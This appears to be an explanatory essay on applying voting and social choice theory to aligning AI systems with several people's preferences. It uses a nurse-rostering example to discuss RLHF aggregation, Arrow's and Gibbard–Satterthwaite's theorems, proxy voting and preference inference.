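# Using voting to align an AI system with the preferences of several people

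## Aligning one AI system with several people, and the voting theory it draws on

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. When a system serves several people whose wishes conflict, it needs a way to turn their preferences into one decision. How a group can do this is the central question of social choice theory, a field between economics and mathematics that grew out of eighteenth-century work on elections. In one proposed method, software learns a model of each person, and these models vote repeatedly until the result settles.

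Hospital scheduling shows the problem on a small scale. For *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) held four focus groups with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff in German-speaking Switzerland. Many wanted stable shifts, especially at weekends, and the ability to swap shifts within the team. They also expected an AI system to honour personal wishes, such as no late shift on a certain day. Fairness and a say in the planning mattered to 18 of the 21. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* describes rosters that a nurse leader draws up by hand as slow to make and prone to bias from personal relationships. Some of the Swiss staff hoped that software would be a neutral arbiter, but they also recognised that no system could grant every request.

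An arbiter needs a rule for deciding whose request takes priority. A program that maximises a weighted sum of satisfied wishes already has such a rule in its weights, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. According to *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, most nurse-scheduling systems give no interpretable reason for the schedules they produce, and the literature contains almost no formal audits of their fairness.

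Suppose that a ward has nine nurses and that the system has drafted three rosters. Roster A keeps everyone's shifts fixed. Roster B fixes the weekends and leaves weekday shifts open to swaps. Roster C lets the nurses fill in the whole month themselves. The nurses rank the drafts like this:

| Number of nurses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
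| 2 | B | C | A |

Elicitation means filling in this table by asking people what they prefer or observing what they choose. It is harder than it looks because people's behaviour doesn't always reflect their preferences. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists habit, fatigue, context and tactical behaviour among the reasons. A nurse who has accepted every night shift for a year may like nights or may just be used to them. Aggregation is the step from the table to a single roster. It is still necessary even though we assume the table is complete and accurate, because the table doesn't determine which roster to post.

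A list of everyone's rankings, like this one, is called a preference profile. It contains only ordinal information, meaning the order of each person's preferences but not their strength. A utility is a number for how much a person values an option. Differences between utilities show how strongly the person prefers one option to another, which is called cardinal information. A nurse who ranks A over B over C might have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, or of 10, 1 and 0. Her ranking is the same either way, but getting B instead of A would lower her utility by 1 in the first case and by 9 in the second.

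### How comparisons become a single score

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly align them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function r that scores each response, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

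The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. The developer picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, r is a neural network, so it can also score responses no annotator has read.

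When the nine nurses compare every pair of rosters and the system pools their answers, five prefer B to A, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.45 above both A and C, which tie. (When every pair comes up equally often, the order of the scores always matches the Borda count, a voting rule explained below.) The model then predicts that 61% of the nurses prefer B to A and 50% prefer C to A, but the true share is 56% in both cases. It is impossible to tell from the three scores that four nurses like A best and the other five like it least.

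This loss follows from an assumption in RLHF. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF presumes a single true reward function, which human choices reflect with some noise. That is harmless when annotators broadly agree, but when they disagree on principle, the fit treats their disagreement as error and averages it away. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that training a reward model on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors produces a system that optimises an implicit aggregation rule, which may not match society's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several recent results on undesirable properties of models trained this way, including the down-weighting of minority groups.

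The last training step can enlarge a small gap in scores. Developers reward high scores and penalise drift from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β at 1, the nurses' gap of 0.45 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 1.6. With β at 10, it multiplies them by about 90, so a response that only a bare majority preferred in the feedback can become nearly certain in the output.

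### Four ways to count nine rankings

Voting theory makes the aggregation rule explicit. Under plurality, each person names one option, and the option named most often wins. Roster A gets 4 votes, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so A wins, although five of the nine nurses rank it last.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters. B gets one point from each of seven nurses and two points from each of the other two, for a total of 11. A and C get 8 each, so B wins.

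A third approach is to compare the options two at a time and see which one a majority prefers. B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3. This makes B the Condorcet winner, an option that wins all its head-to-head contests, named after the Marquis de Condorcet. C also beats A by 5 to 4, so majorities rank the rosters B, C, A, the reverse of the plurality order.

Many elections instead use a runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of those votes to that voter's next choice, and repeats until one option has a majority. Here B drops out with 2 votes, both go to C, and C wins 5 to 4. So each of the three rosters wins under some respectable rule, even though the voters' preferences stay the same.

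Head-to-head voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose one of the three nurses who rank C first now ranks C over A over B. A then beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The result is a majority cycle, in which the group's preferences form a circle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever roster the system posts, a majority would prefer a specific alternative. Condorcet described the effect in 1785. It can occur with only three people, if they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, because A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1.

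A cycle can make the choice of rule matter even more. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and a cycle, in which the Borda count, the runoff, and a method that discards the narrowest majority each rank a different option first.

### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had studied the properties of particular voting rules. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the form of his theorem now in general use. It concerns procedures that take a ranking of the options, with ties allowed, from each person in a finite group and return a group preference over the same options, and it places five conditions on them.

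- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure returns a result for every logically possible profile. This rules out procedures that work only when people's preferences happen to fit together.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties. This rules out head-to-head majority voting, because of cycles.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result places x above y. This rules out procedures that override a unanimous group.
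- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want. This rules out copying the head nurse's ranking each month.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the result orders x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y. This rules out the Borda count. A and C tie at 8 points in the nurses' profile, but if one of the four nurses who rank A first moves B from second place to last, C rises to 9 and passes A. No nurse has changed her mind about A against C.

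Arrow's theorem: with more than two options, no procedure satisfies all five conditions.

Arrow's theorem uses only ordinal information, meaning the order in which each person ranks the options. Arrow deliberately left out how strongly people prefer one option to another, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who thinks utilities can be compared between people can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but then has to measure and compare them.

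Unrestricted domain may also be stronger than a hospital needs. Arrow required it because one chooses the procedure before knowing the preferences, as a hospital does when it buys a scheduling system, but the hospital may still know something about the shape of its nurses' preferences. The three rosters lie on a line from rigid to flexible, and in the original table nobody ranks the middle one last. Preferences are called single-peaked when people like an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side, and such preferences never produce a majority cycle. If an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite wins every head-to-head contest. Four nurses favour A, two favour B and three favour C, so the fifth of the nine favours B, and B wins. The nurse whose change of mind created the cycle ranked B last, so the preferences were no longer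 single-peaked.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow took voters' rankings as given. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently asked whether voters have reason to report their rankings truthfully. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, states the result for voting rules that take any profile of rankings over at least three options and return exactly one winner. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking. If a strategyproof rule also lets every option win for at least one profile, it is a dictatorship.

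Under every non-dictatorial rule for choosing one of three or more rosters, there is some situation in which a nurse gets a roster she prefers by misstating what she wants. The nurses' own profile is such a situation under plurality if ties between A and C are broken in favour of C. The two nurses who rank B first end up with A, their last choice. If one of them votes for C instead, A and C tie at 4 votes each, and the tie-break gives her C, her second choice.

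The theorem does not cover votes between two options, where ordinary majority voting is strategyproof, or rules that use a lottery. Where it does apply, it shows only that some preference profile rewards misreporting, not how often such profiles occur in real groups.

Changing the form of the ballot does not generally avoid this problem. Vlek's lecture on the 1973 paper, *Allan Gibbard*, presents Gibbard's broader theorem, which covers any procedure in which people act and an outcome follows, including scoring options out of ten. If such a procedure has at least three possible outcomes, and everyone always has a best action that does not depend on what the others do, it is also dictatorial.

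Conitzer and colleagues show how an evaluator could vote strategically when giving feedback to an AI system. Two evaluators rate a response at 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the system averages the ratings and everyone reports honestly, the result is 5. By reporting 0, the third evaluator can lower it to 4, which is closer to the 3 she thinks is right. If the system takes the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports. The median is strategyproof here as long as each evaluator only wants the final rating to be close to the one she thinks is right. Such preferences are single-peaked, so the same restriction that prevents cycles also avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility result. The proposal to let learned models of people vote repeatedly instead allows for voters who adjust their ballots in response to one another.

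### Whether the theorems limit RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, drew a strong conclusion from results of this kind. Mishra treats the annotators in RLHF as voters who rank possible conversations, and a training procedure as a rule that combines their rankings. Arrow's theorem then applies, and Mishra infers that there is no unique voting rule by which annotators could align a model while the developer treats them all equally. An example has 30%, 45% and 25% of annotators putting three different conversations first. Plurality selects the one with 45%, while a runoff selects the one with 30%, which picks up the votes of the eliminated third. (Mishra's text has these two winners the wrong way round.)

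A second argument rests on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that no method of choice can accept every profile, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide one matter that is private to them. *Aggregation* retells Sen's example of a prude and a libertine who have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If the prude decides about his own reading, nobody reading the book ranks above the prude reading it. If the libertine decides about his, the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both would rather the prude read it than the libertine, so the three rankings form a cycle. Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot respect the private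 ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and therefore cannot achieve universal alignment. Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for narrower groups of users.

The theorems support a weaker conclusion than this. Plurality, the Borda count and the runoff all treat every voter equally, and Arrow's theorem rules out none of them. It shows that each must violate at least one of the five conditions, so somebody has to choose which to give up. That is a good reason to publish the rule, but only weak support for calling alignment impossible. Sen's theorem likewise shows that its requirements conflict for some profiles, not for all. They do not conflict in Mishra's own example, in which two annotators rank three statements about a political party. If each annotator decides the order of one pair, the statements still fall into a consistent order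 that satisfies unanimity. The conflict arises only when people care a good deal about what others read or receive. Such preferences are fairly common in disputes over what a chatbot may say to anyone, but rarer when each user gets a separately adjusted system.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that results about elections cannot be applied to RLHF unchanged. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas RLHF has endless possible prompts and responses, of which evaluators see only a sample. Voters in the textbook model rank every candidate, while each RLHF evaluator compares a few pairs, and different evaluators see different pairs. An election has to produce a winner, but a reward model has to score any response, including those that nobody has judged.

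Some classical conditions lose their meaning here. Dai and Fleisig see no clear way to translate the condition that an option ranked first by a majority should win, since the aim is no longer to pick one winner. They worry less about strategic reporting when there are very many options and the output is a scoring function. Other conditions need rewriting. Unanimity becomes the requirement that if every evaluator in the population scores one response above another by more than some margin, the reward model must do so too, even for responses absent from the training data. Their version of the Condorcet condition averages the evaluators' differences in score instead of counting how many prefer each response, so a few people with intense preferences could outweigh a mild majority. They call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input cannot work, because which conditions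 are worth having depends on the decision being made.

How much this weakens Mishra's argument depends on the system. If there is one fixed prompt with a handful of responses, and enough comparisons are collected, a reward model that can give each response any score acts as a voting rule. Its scores always form an order, and that order respects unanimity. Arrow's theorem then applies, and the model fails the independence condition. In the nurses' case, the fitted scores for A and C are tied, but the tie breaks when one nurse moves B. Nine nurses with three rosters are very close to the textbook setting. But next month's rosters will be new, and a system that has to score them without asking everybody again faces Dai and Fleisig's problem as well as Arrow's.

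Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the aggregation rule openly. In one of their designs, a jury ranks the candidate responses, a stated rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, the system learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. For each user query, it then simulates a vote among a representative population of such raters and returns the winning response. They also suggest checking which classical conditions matter most for AI, and single out robustness to near-duplicates, since a chatbot can easily generate the same answer twice in slightly different words. In the nurses' profile, if the system drafts two almost identical versions of roster A and A's four supporters split evenly between them, plurality elects C with 3 votes.

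### Four kinds of evidence

Proofs, simulations, studies of people and experiments with language models can all help show whether designs like these would work. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, which testing cannot do, but it doesn't show how common those cases are. For example, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that for some combination of preferences, a nurse could gain by misreporting their own, but not whether this would happen in a hospital once a decade or every month.

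Simulations can estimate how often different voting rules produce good outcomes. A researcher generates thousands of artificial electorates, has programs vote in them under different rules, and counts the outcomes that are good by some chosen measure. The counts hold for the preferences and behaviour the researcher programmed, and generating preferences differently can reverse the results.

Only studies of people can check those inputs. They can show whether real preferences are single-peaked, whether a model fitted to someone's past choices predicts the next one, and whether people accept a decision that software made on their behalf. Their samples tend to be small and particular. A study of 21 Swiss health workers, for example, is a good source on what nurses want from a roster, but it gives little evidence of how nine nurses would rank three rosters.

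Experiments with language models test the whole process, from conflicting feedback through training to the system's final behavior, and measure whose preferences its outputs satisfy. Recruiting real groups of users is expensive, so researchers may use another language model to simulate them. Any errors in how that model represents people then carry over into the results.

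## The proposal that learned proxies vote repeatedly until they settle

In 2020, a writer using the name SDM published an online post on how an AI system could serve a group of people, with a hospital's operations as one example. The post sketches a line of research but contains no new experiments or proofs. It proposes a method with four steps.

1. Learn each person's preferences from two kinds of evidence, what they do and what they approve of, along with some explicit assumptions about what counts as a bias. This gives one reward model per person.
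2. Build a proxy from each reward model. The proxy is a software agent that votes in the person's place and learns by trial and error which ballots bring results that the reward model scores highly.
3. Put the proxies into a vote that repeats, so that each can change its ballot after seeing the result.
4. Stop when there is an unambiguous winner.

SDM's case for repeating the vote starts from the impossibility theorems. Any one-round rule has to give up some desirable property, so a designer might as well accept strategic voting and use it to reach a stable outcome. SDM also doubted that simple statistical pooling would be enough. A kidney-exchange study had combined participants' judgments with a Bradley–Terry model, but SDM thought such a method could not handle continuous action spaces, where the options are quantities such as hours or doses. The post's evidence that repeated voting works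 was a simulation with very simple learning agents, presented as a proof of concept.

### Learning from actions and from approval

What people do depends on what they want, what they believe and the mistakes they tend to make. Even unlimited observation of their behaviour cannot separate these without outside assumptions. SDM proposes getting some of the missing information from people's judgements of their own actions. People sometimes disapprove of what they do, and if their preferences are the same when they act and when they judge, the difference must come from bias.

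SDM gives the example that people discount the future more in what they do than in what they say. Suppose a nurse regularly gives up two days off next month to get one this week. Judging by her actions, a later day off is worth 0.5 of a day off now. But when the scheduling system shows her draft trades for her approval, she accepts losing at most five later days for every four gained now, which makes a later day worth 0.8 of a day now.

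Let w be the weight she really gives to a later day, and let a and s be the distortions in her actions and her approvals. Her actions imply w × a = 0.5, and her approvals imply w × s = 0.8. Dividing the first by the second cancels w and gives a/s = 0.625. The system can infer that her actions discount the future more than her approvals do, but it can't determine w. The value of w is 0.8 if her approvals are undistorted, 0.5 if she acts on her real preferences and approves of whatever sounds responsible, and could be 1 if both are distorted.

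So besides assuming stable preferences, the method needs some information about which source to trust. SDM accepts that people would still have to label examples of biases. The method is meant to reduce how many they label, but SDM leaves the size of that reduction as an empirical question.

The assumption of stable preferences can fail too. A nurse at the end of a run of night shifts may really want tomorrow off more than she did when she filled in the form. SDM requires that preferences and beliefs differ less between actions and approvals than biases do. As a first test, it suggests training one system on a person's behaviour and another on the same person's judgments, then checking whether they act differently. If they act the same, the second source can make the estimate more precise but cannot remove any bias.

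### What repetition changes

Suppose the proxies are perfect and vote by plurality on the three rosters from the nurses' ward. Four nurses rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. Ties go to the roster that comes first alphabetically. Each row below is an equilibrium, because no single proxy can get a better result by changing its ballot.

| Ballots | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
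|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proxy names its nurse's favourite | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| The proxies of B's two supporters name C | 4 | 0 | 5 | C |
| The proxies of C's three supporters name B | 4 | 5 | 0 | B |

The nurses' preferences and the voting rule are the same in every row, yet each roster can be the settled result. If the proxies start with honest ballots and change their votes one at a time, the vote stops at once with A, which five of the nine nurses rank last. If the proxies for B's two supporters switch to C together, C wins. If the proxies for all five nurses who rank A last switch to their second choices at the same moment, B and C swap vote totals and A still wins.

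Stability alone is weak evidence that a result is good. If all nine proxies vote for the same roster, no single proxy can change the outcome by switching its vote, so the result is stable even if every nurse hates it.

The stopping rule can also decide the result. In the version of the ward's preferences with a majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose a majority may replace the current roster at any time, and the process starts at A. C replaces A, B replaces C, A replaces B, and the cycle begins again. If the process stops after one replacement, the result is C. After two it is B, and after three it is A.

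Repeating the vote does not avoid the problem identified by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either. Once a designer has fixed the voting rule, the starting ballots, the order of moves and the stopping rule, the nurses' actions determine the roster. Gibbard's broader theorem covers such procedures, so if at least three rosters can win and no nurse is a dictator, the nurses cannot all have a strategy that is best whatever their colleagues do. The proxy votes tactically for the nurse, but she may still gain by misleading it about her preferences, for example by disapproving of rosters she would happily accept. This form of the theorem does not cover proxies that choose ballots partly at random, because they produce a lottery over rosters.

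Arrow's theorem concerns group rankings, whereas a repeated vote produces only a winner. One way to get a ranking is to run the vote on two rosters at a time. With only two options, the proxies have no reason to vote tactically, so the results are ordinary majority decisions, which can form a cycle. Another way is to remove each winner and vote again on the remaining rosters. This always gives a ranking, so it must violate one of Arrow's other conditions.

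SDM called these impossibility results inevitable, but claimed that repetition would reduce reliance on the features of any one voting method. In the ward, the result also depends on the starting ballots and the order of moves, which somebody has to choose. Repetition does let proxies learn which options have a realistic chance, whereas voters in a single plurality round can only guess. Software can also run thousands of rounds at little cost. The theorems cannot determine how often this leads to better winners, because that depends on how the proxies learn and what the voters want.

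### Options that are quantities

The argument about continuous action spaces is weaker than it looks. The neural networks used as reward models in RLHF can score new items, unlike a Bradley–Terry model that stores a separate score for each item on a fixed list.

There are also direct methods for combining quantities. In the lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on voting and AI, asks how a government could combine people's views on environmental trade-offs. One voter thinks a bag of landfill trash is as bad as using 2 gallons of gasoline, and that using a gallon is as bad as clearing 100 square metres of forest. To be consistent, this voter must also think a bag is as bad as clearing 200 square metres. The second voter equates a bag with 1 gallon, a gallon with 300 square metres, and so a bag with 300 square metres. The third voter's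 figures are 3 gallons, 200 square metres and 600 square metres.

Taking the median of each figure gives 2, 200 and 300, which are inconsistent because 2 × 200 is 400. Conitzer resolves this without repeated voting by choosing consistent figures that minimise the total distance from the voters' figures, measured on a logarithmic scale. One answer for these voters is 2, 200 and 400. Among the rules he considers, only the logarithmic version gives results that don't depend on the units, subject to a technical condition.

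Voting is also difficult to apply to quantities. If nine proxies can each name any number of flexible shifts, they may name nine different numbers, and plurality then produces a nine-way tie. Someone has to draw up a shortlist first, and the choice of shortlist can decide the winner. Since each proxy contains a numerical reward function, a system could instead look for the action with the highest total reward, but this would require the nurses' rewards to be on a comparable scale.

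### Models, theories and delegates as voters

The idea of letting models of people vote is older than SDM's post. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues suggested letting models of several people's moral values vote on the available actions, or using only the values that all the models share. They proposed this because people disagree about which moral considerations matter and which matter most. They also argued that combining the models may cancel out mistakes particular to individuals, which could make the system morally better than any one person. That works for mistakes people make independently, but voting would not remove a prejudice that most of the group shares.

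A companion paper from the same year, which Conitzer quotes in his slides, left open whose preferences should count, which voting rule to use, and how to remove bias and confusion from people's judgments. SDM tries to address the last problem with its two sources of evidence. Later researchers developed the voting part as virtual democracy, in which learned models vote in place of people because there isn't time to consult them on each decision. In SDM, the models also keep adjusting their ballots in response to one another.

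A similar idea in philosophy, the moral parliament, is meant for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom first suggested it in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

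Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. She would choose the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the option most likely to be permissible (50%). If she weighed how much is at stake under each theory, she would probably choose the curry.

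Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This protects minorities, and because delegates negotiate before the vote, the strength of their preferences also counts. The human-welfare delegates have little at stake in one dinner, so they could trade their votes for support on an issue they care about more. SDM's proxies can't make such trades when they vote on a single roster, and can only react to each other's ballots. They could bargain if one process covered several months. For example, a nurse could give up a weekend in March to get one in April.

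Newberry and Ord note that every voting method has at least one important theoretical defect, and they treat the moral parliament as a family of proposals, each completed by different rules. Other philosophers emphasize bargaining, including Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Some decisions don't need a single winner. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss dividing charitable donations in proportion to a donor's confidence in the theories that recommend each charity. Similarly, a ward could use roster A for four months out of nine, C for three and B for two.

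SDM compares the proxies to those in liquid democracy, where people either vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust. But voters in that system choose their proxy and can take their vote back. A learned proxy offers the same protection only if the nurse can see how it voted and overrule it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

SDM presents the method as the nearest practical approximation to a much more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI should act only where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his decision without giving him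 what he wants.

Coherence in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so it differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should also need less agreement than bringing something about. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

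SDM calls the idealised result of repeated proxy voting a coherent extrapolated framework, to distinguish it from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The framework assumes from the start that everyone's preferences count equally and that a voting mechanism combines them, and SDM acknowledges that these are moral assumptions. Yudkowsky's example shows the difference, because under plurality a bloc of 60% that stays together always wins, however weak its preference. But a programmer can write a vote count today, whereas nobody has specified how to calculate humanity's extrapolated wishes. A ward could still borrow the idea of failing safely by returning the decision to the head nurse if the proxies haven't settled after a set number of rounds.

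### Whether to start with one person

Many researchers thought it premature to work on combining people's preferences before anyone could reliably learn one person's. SDM responds using a distinction from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long run, and could keep pursuing those goals after the person's death. A narrow system learns shorter-term goals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

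Christiano thinks the ambitious version looks very hard. It has to settle questions on which people are unsure and inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doesn't see how to do it even with unlimited computing power. He argues that the narrow version could go further than it first appears:

- It could learn goals that are useful for many purposes, such as keeping people in effective control of their AI systems.
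- It could help people to deliberate with fewer errors, so that they work out their deeper values for themselves.
- People with such assistants could carry out sophisticated plans one short-term goal at a time.

He is also unsure that this is enough, because a sufficiently capable system could make much better long-term plans than any human could, and people will eventually want to use those plans.

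SDM reads the narrow approach as a way to avoid the ethical problems of combining preferences, and argues that it only postpones them. A system with modest goals may still have to trade off the wishes of a hundred people. Extending a system built for one person to a small group could also cause errors, because it would meet situations unlike those in its training. The roster program is narrow by the definition in *What is narrow value learning?*, which asks for wanted behaviour in a limited domain without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances, but it still has to choose among nine nurses. Even Christiano's assistant has to consider other people to avoid inconveniencing them.

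This reply shows that some method of aggregation is necessary, but not that the method should be repeated voting. SDM also argued that if AI advanced quickly after GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, there might be no time to perfect elicitation first. RLHF combined many annotators' judgments into one score before either problem was solved.

### Votes as evidence of a shared preference

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed treating aggregation as a problem of statistical inference. The method assumes that there is an optimal set of preferences, U\*, and that people's votes, V, are evidence about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives

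P(U\* | V) ∝ P(V | U\*) × P(U\*)

The noise model, P(V | U\*), gives the probability of the votes V if U\* were the right answer. The prior, P(U\*), is how plausible each answer was before the vote. A designer could protect rights by giving any answer that violates them an extremely low prior. A separate decision rule then turns the resulting probabilities into an action.

This builds on an old interpretation of voting, which assumes that there is a correct outcome and that each voter perceives it with some noise. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) take this approach in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. Given a model of the noise, one can calculate which outcome makes the votes most probable. *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* compares this with a different justification, in which a rule selects the consensus nearest to the actual votes, and gives conditions under which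 the two coincide.

The interpretation makes good sense if the nurses are judging a matter of fact, such as which roster will leave fewer shifts unfilled. Suppose each nurse independently has a 60% chance of being right, and A and B are equally plausible beforehand. If five nurses pick B and four pick A, the odds in favour of B are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so B has a 60% chance of being correct. If 50 pick B and 40 pick A, the ten-vote lead raises the odds to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the chance to 98%.

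The same calculation is misleading if the nurses want different things. In both wards 44% prefer A, but in the larger ward the system puts the probability that those nurses are mistaken close to 1, and more data only raises it. The votes may also not be independent. If the nurses all formed their view from one colleague's advice, nine votes may carry little more information than one.

Millidge calls the model with a single optimum naive and suggests adding clusters of people with different values. The ward might then have one cluster that wants stable shifts and another that wants flexible ones. The system no longer has to treat their disagreement as error, but the designer must decide how much each cluster counts and how to choose between their preferences. Suppose the clusters have four and five nurses and count in proportion to their size. If the system always chooses the most probable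 preference, the smaller cluster never gets its way. Another of Millidge's options is to draw a preference at random each month, which would give the smaller cluster its way in about four months out of nine.

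## Proofs about inferring one person's utilities and comparing them with another's

The system has to infer the nurses' utilities from their behaviour before proxies can vote on their behalf or a program can add those utilities up. Without further assumptions, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine whether a nurse's choices reflect her wishes or her mistakes, or how strong her wishes are compared with a colleague's.

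### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. It models a person as a reward function, R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π, listing what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The paper gives the observer an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the policy is already known perfectly. The observer only has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this policy, so that p(R) = π.

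Suppose a nurse accepts every night shift and refuses every late Friday shift. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three explanations:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for accepting nights and refusing late Fridays, 0 for anything else | She does what she wants |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for accepting nights and refusing late Fridays, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
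| Indifferent: takes the same actions whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |

A more natural explanation might be that she likes the night-shift bonus and dislikes late Fridays, but takes more nights than she wants because she finds it hard to refuse her supervisor. This also fits her behavior, as does any reward function, because one can always define a planner that ignores the rewards and outputs her actual policy. Since all these explanations predict the same actions in every situation, watching her for longer can't show which is right.

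*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make exactly the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a person uses to predict. It does matter to a program that acts on the reward function, because the program would give the nurse more nights under the first explanation and fewer under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the system obtains. They apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could produce. The nurse's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

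### Why simplicity does not decide

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

The simplest explanation of the nurse's behavior consists of a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any explanation in the table. For the first row, this code gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and adds a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. Each row is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation.

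A similar argument works for the natural explanation. Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward and add a line to the planner that reverses the signs back before it chooses. The new explanation is about as simple as the original and predicts the same behaviour, but it implies that everything the nurse seemed to like is bad for her.

Both arguments assume a programming language in which these operations are short. One could design a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest code, but one would already need to know that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the natural explanation the simplest either.

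Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex than the three in the table, and they cite evidence about biases. In one experiment, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would need a figure for every such effect. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and within the same person. This evidence is qualitative, but the problem of reversed signs remains even if the conjecture is false.

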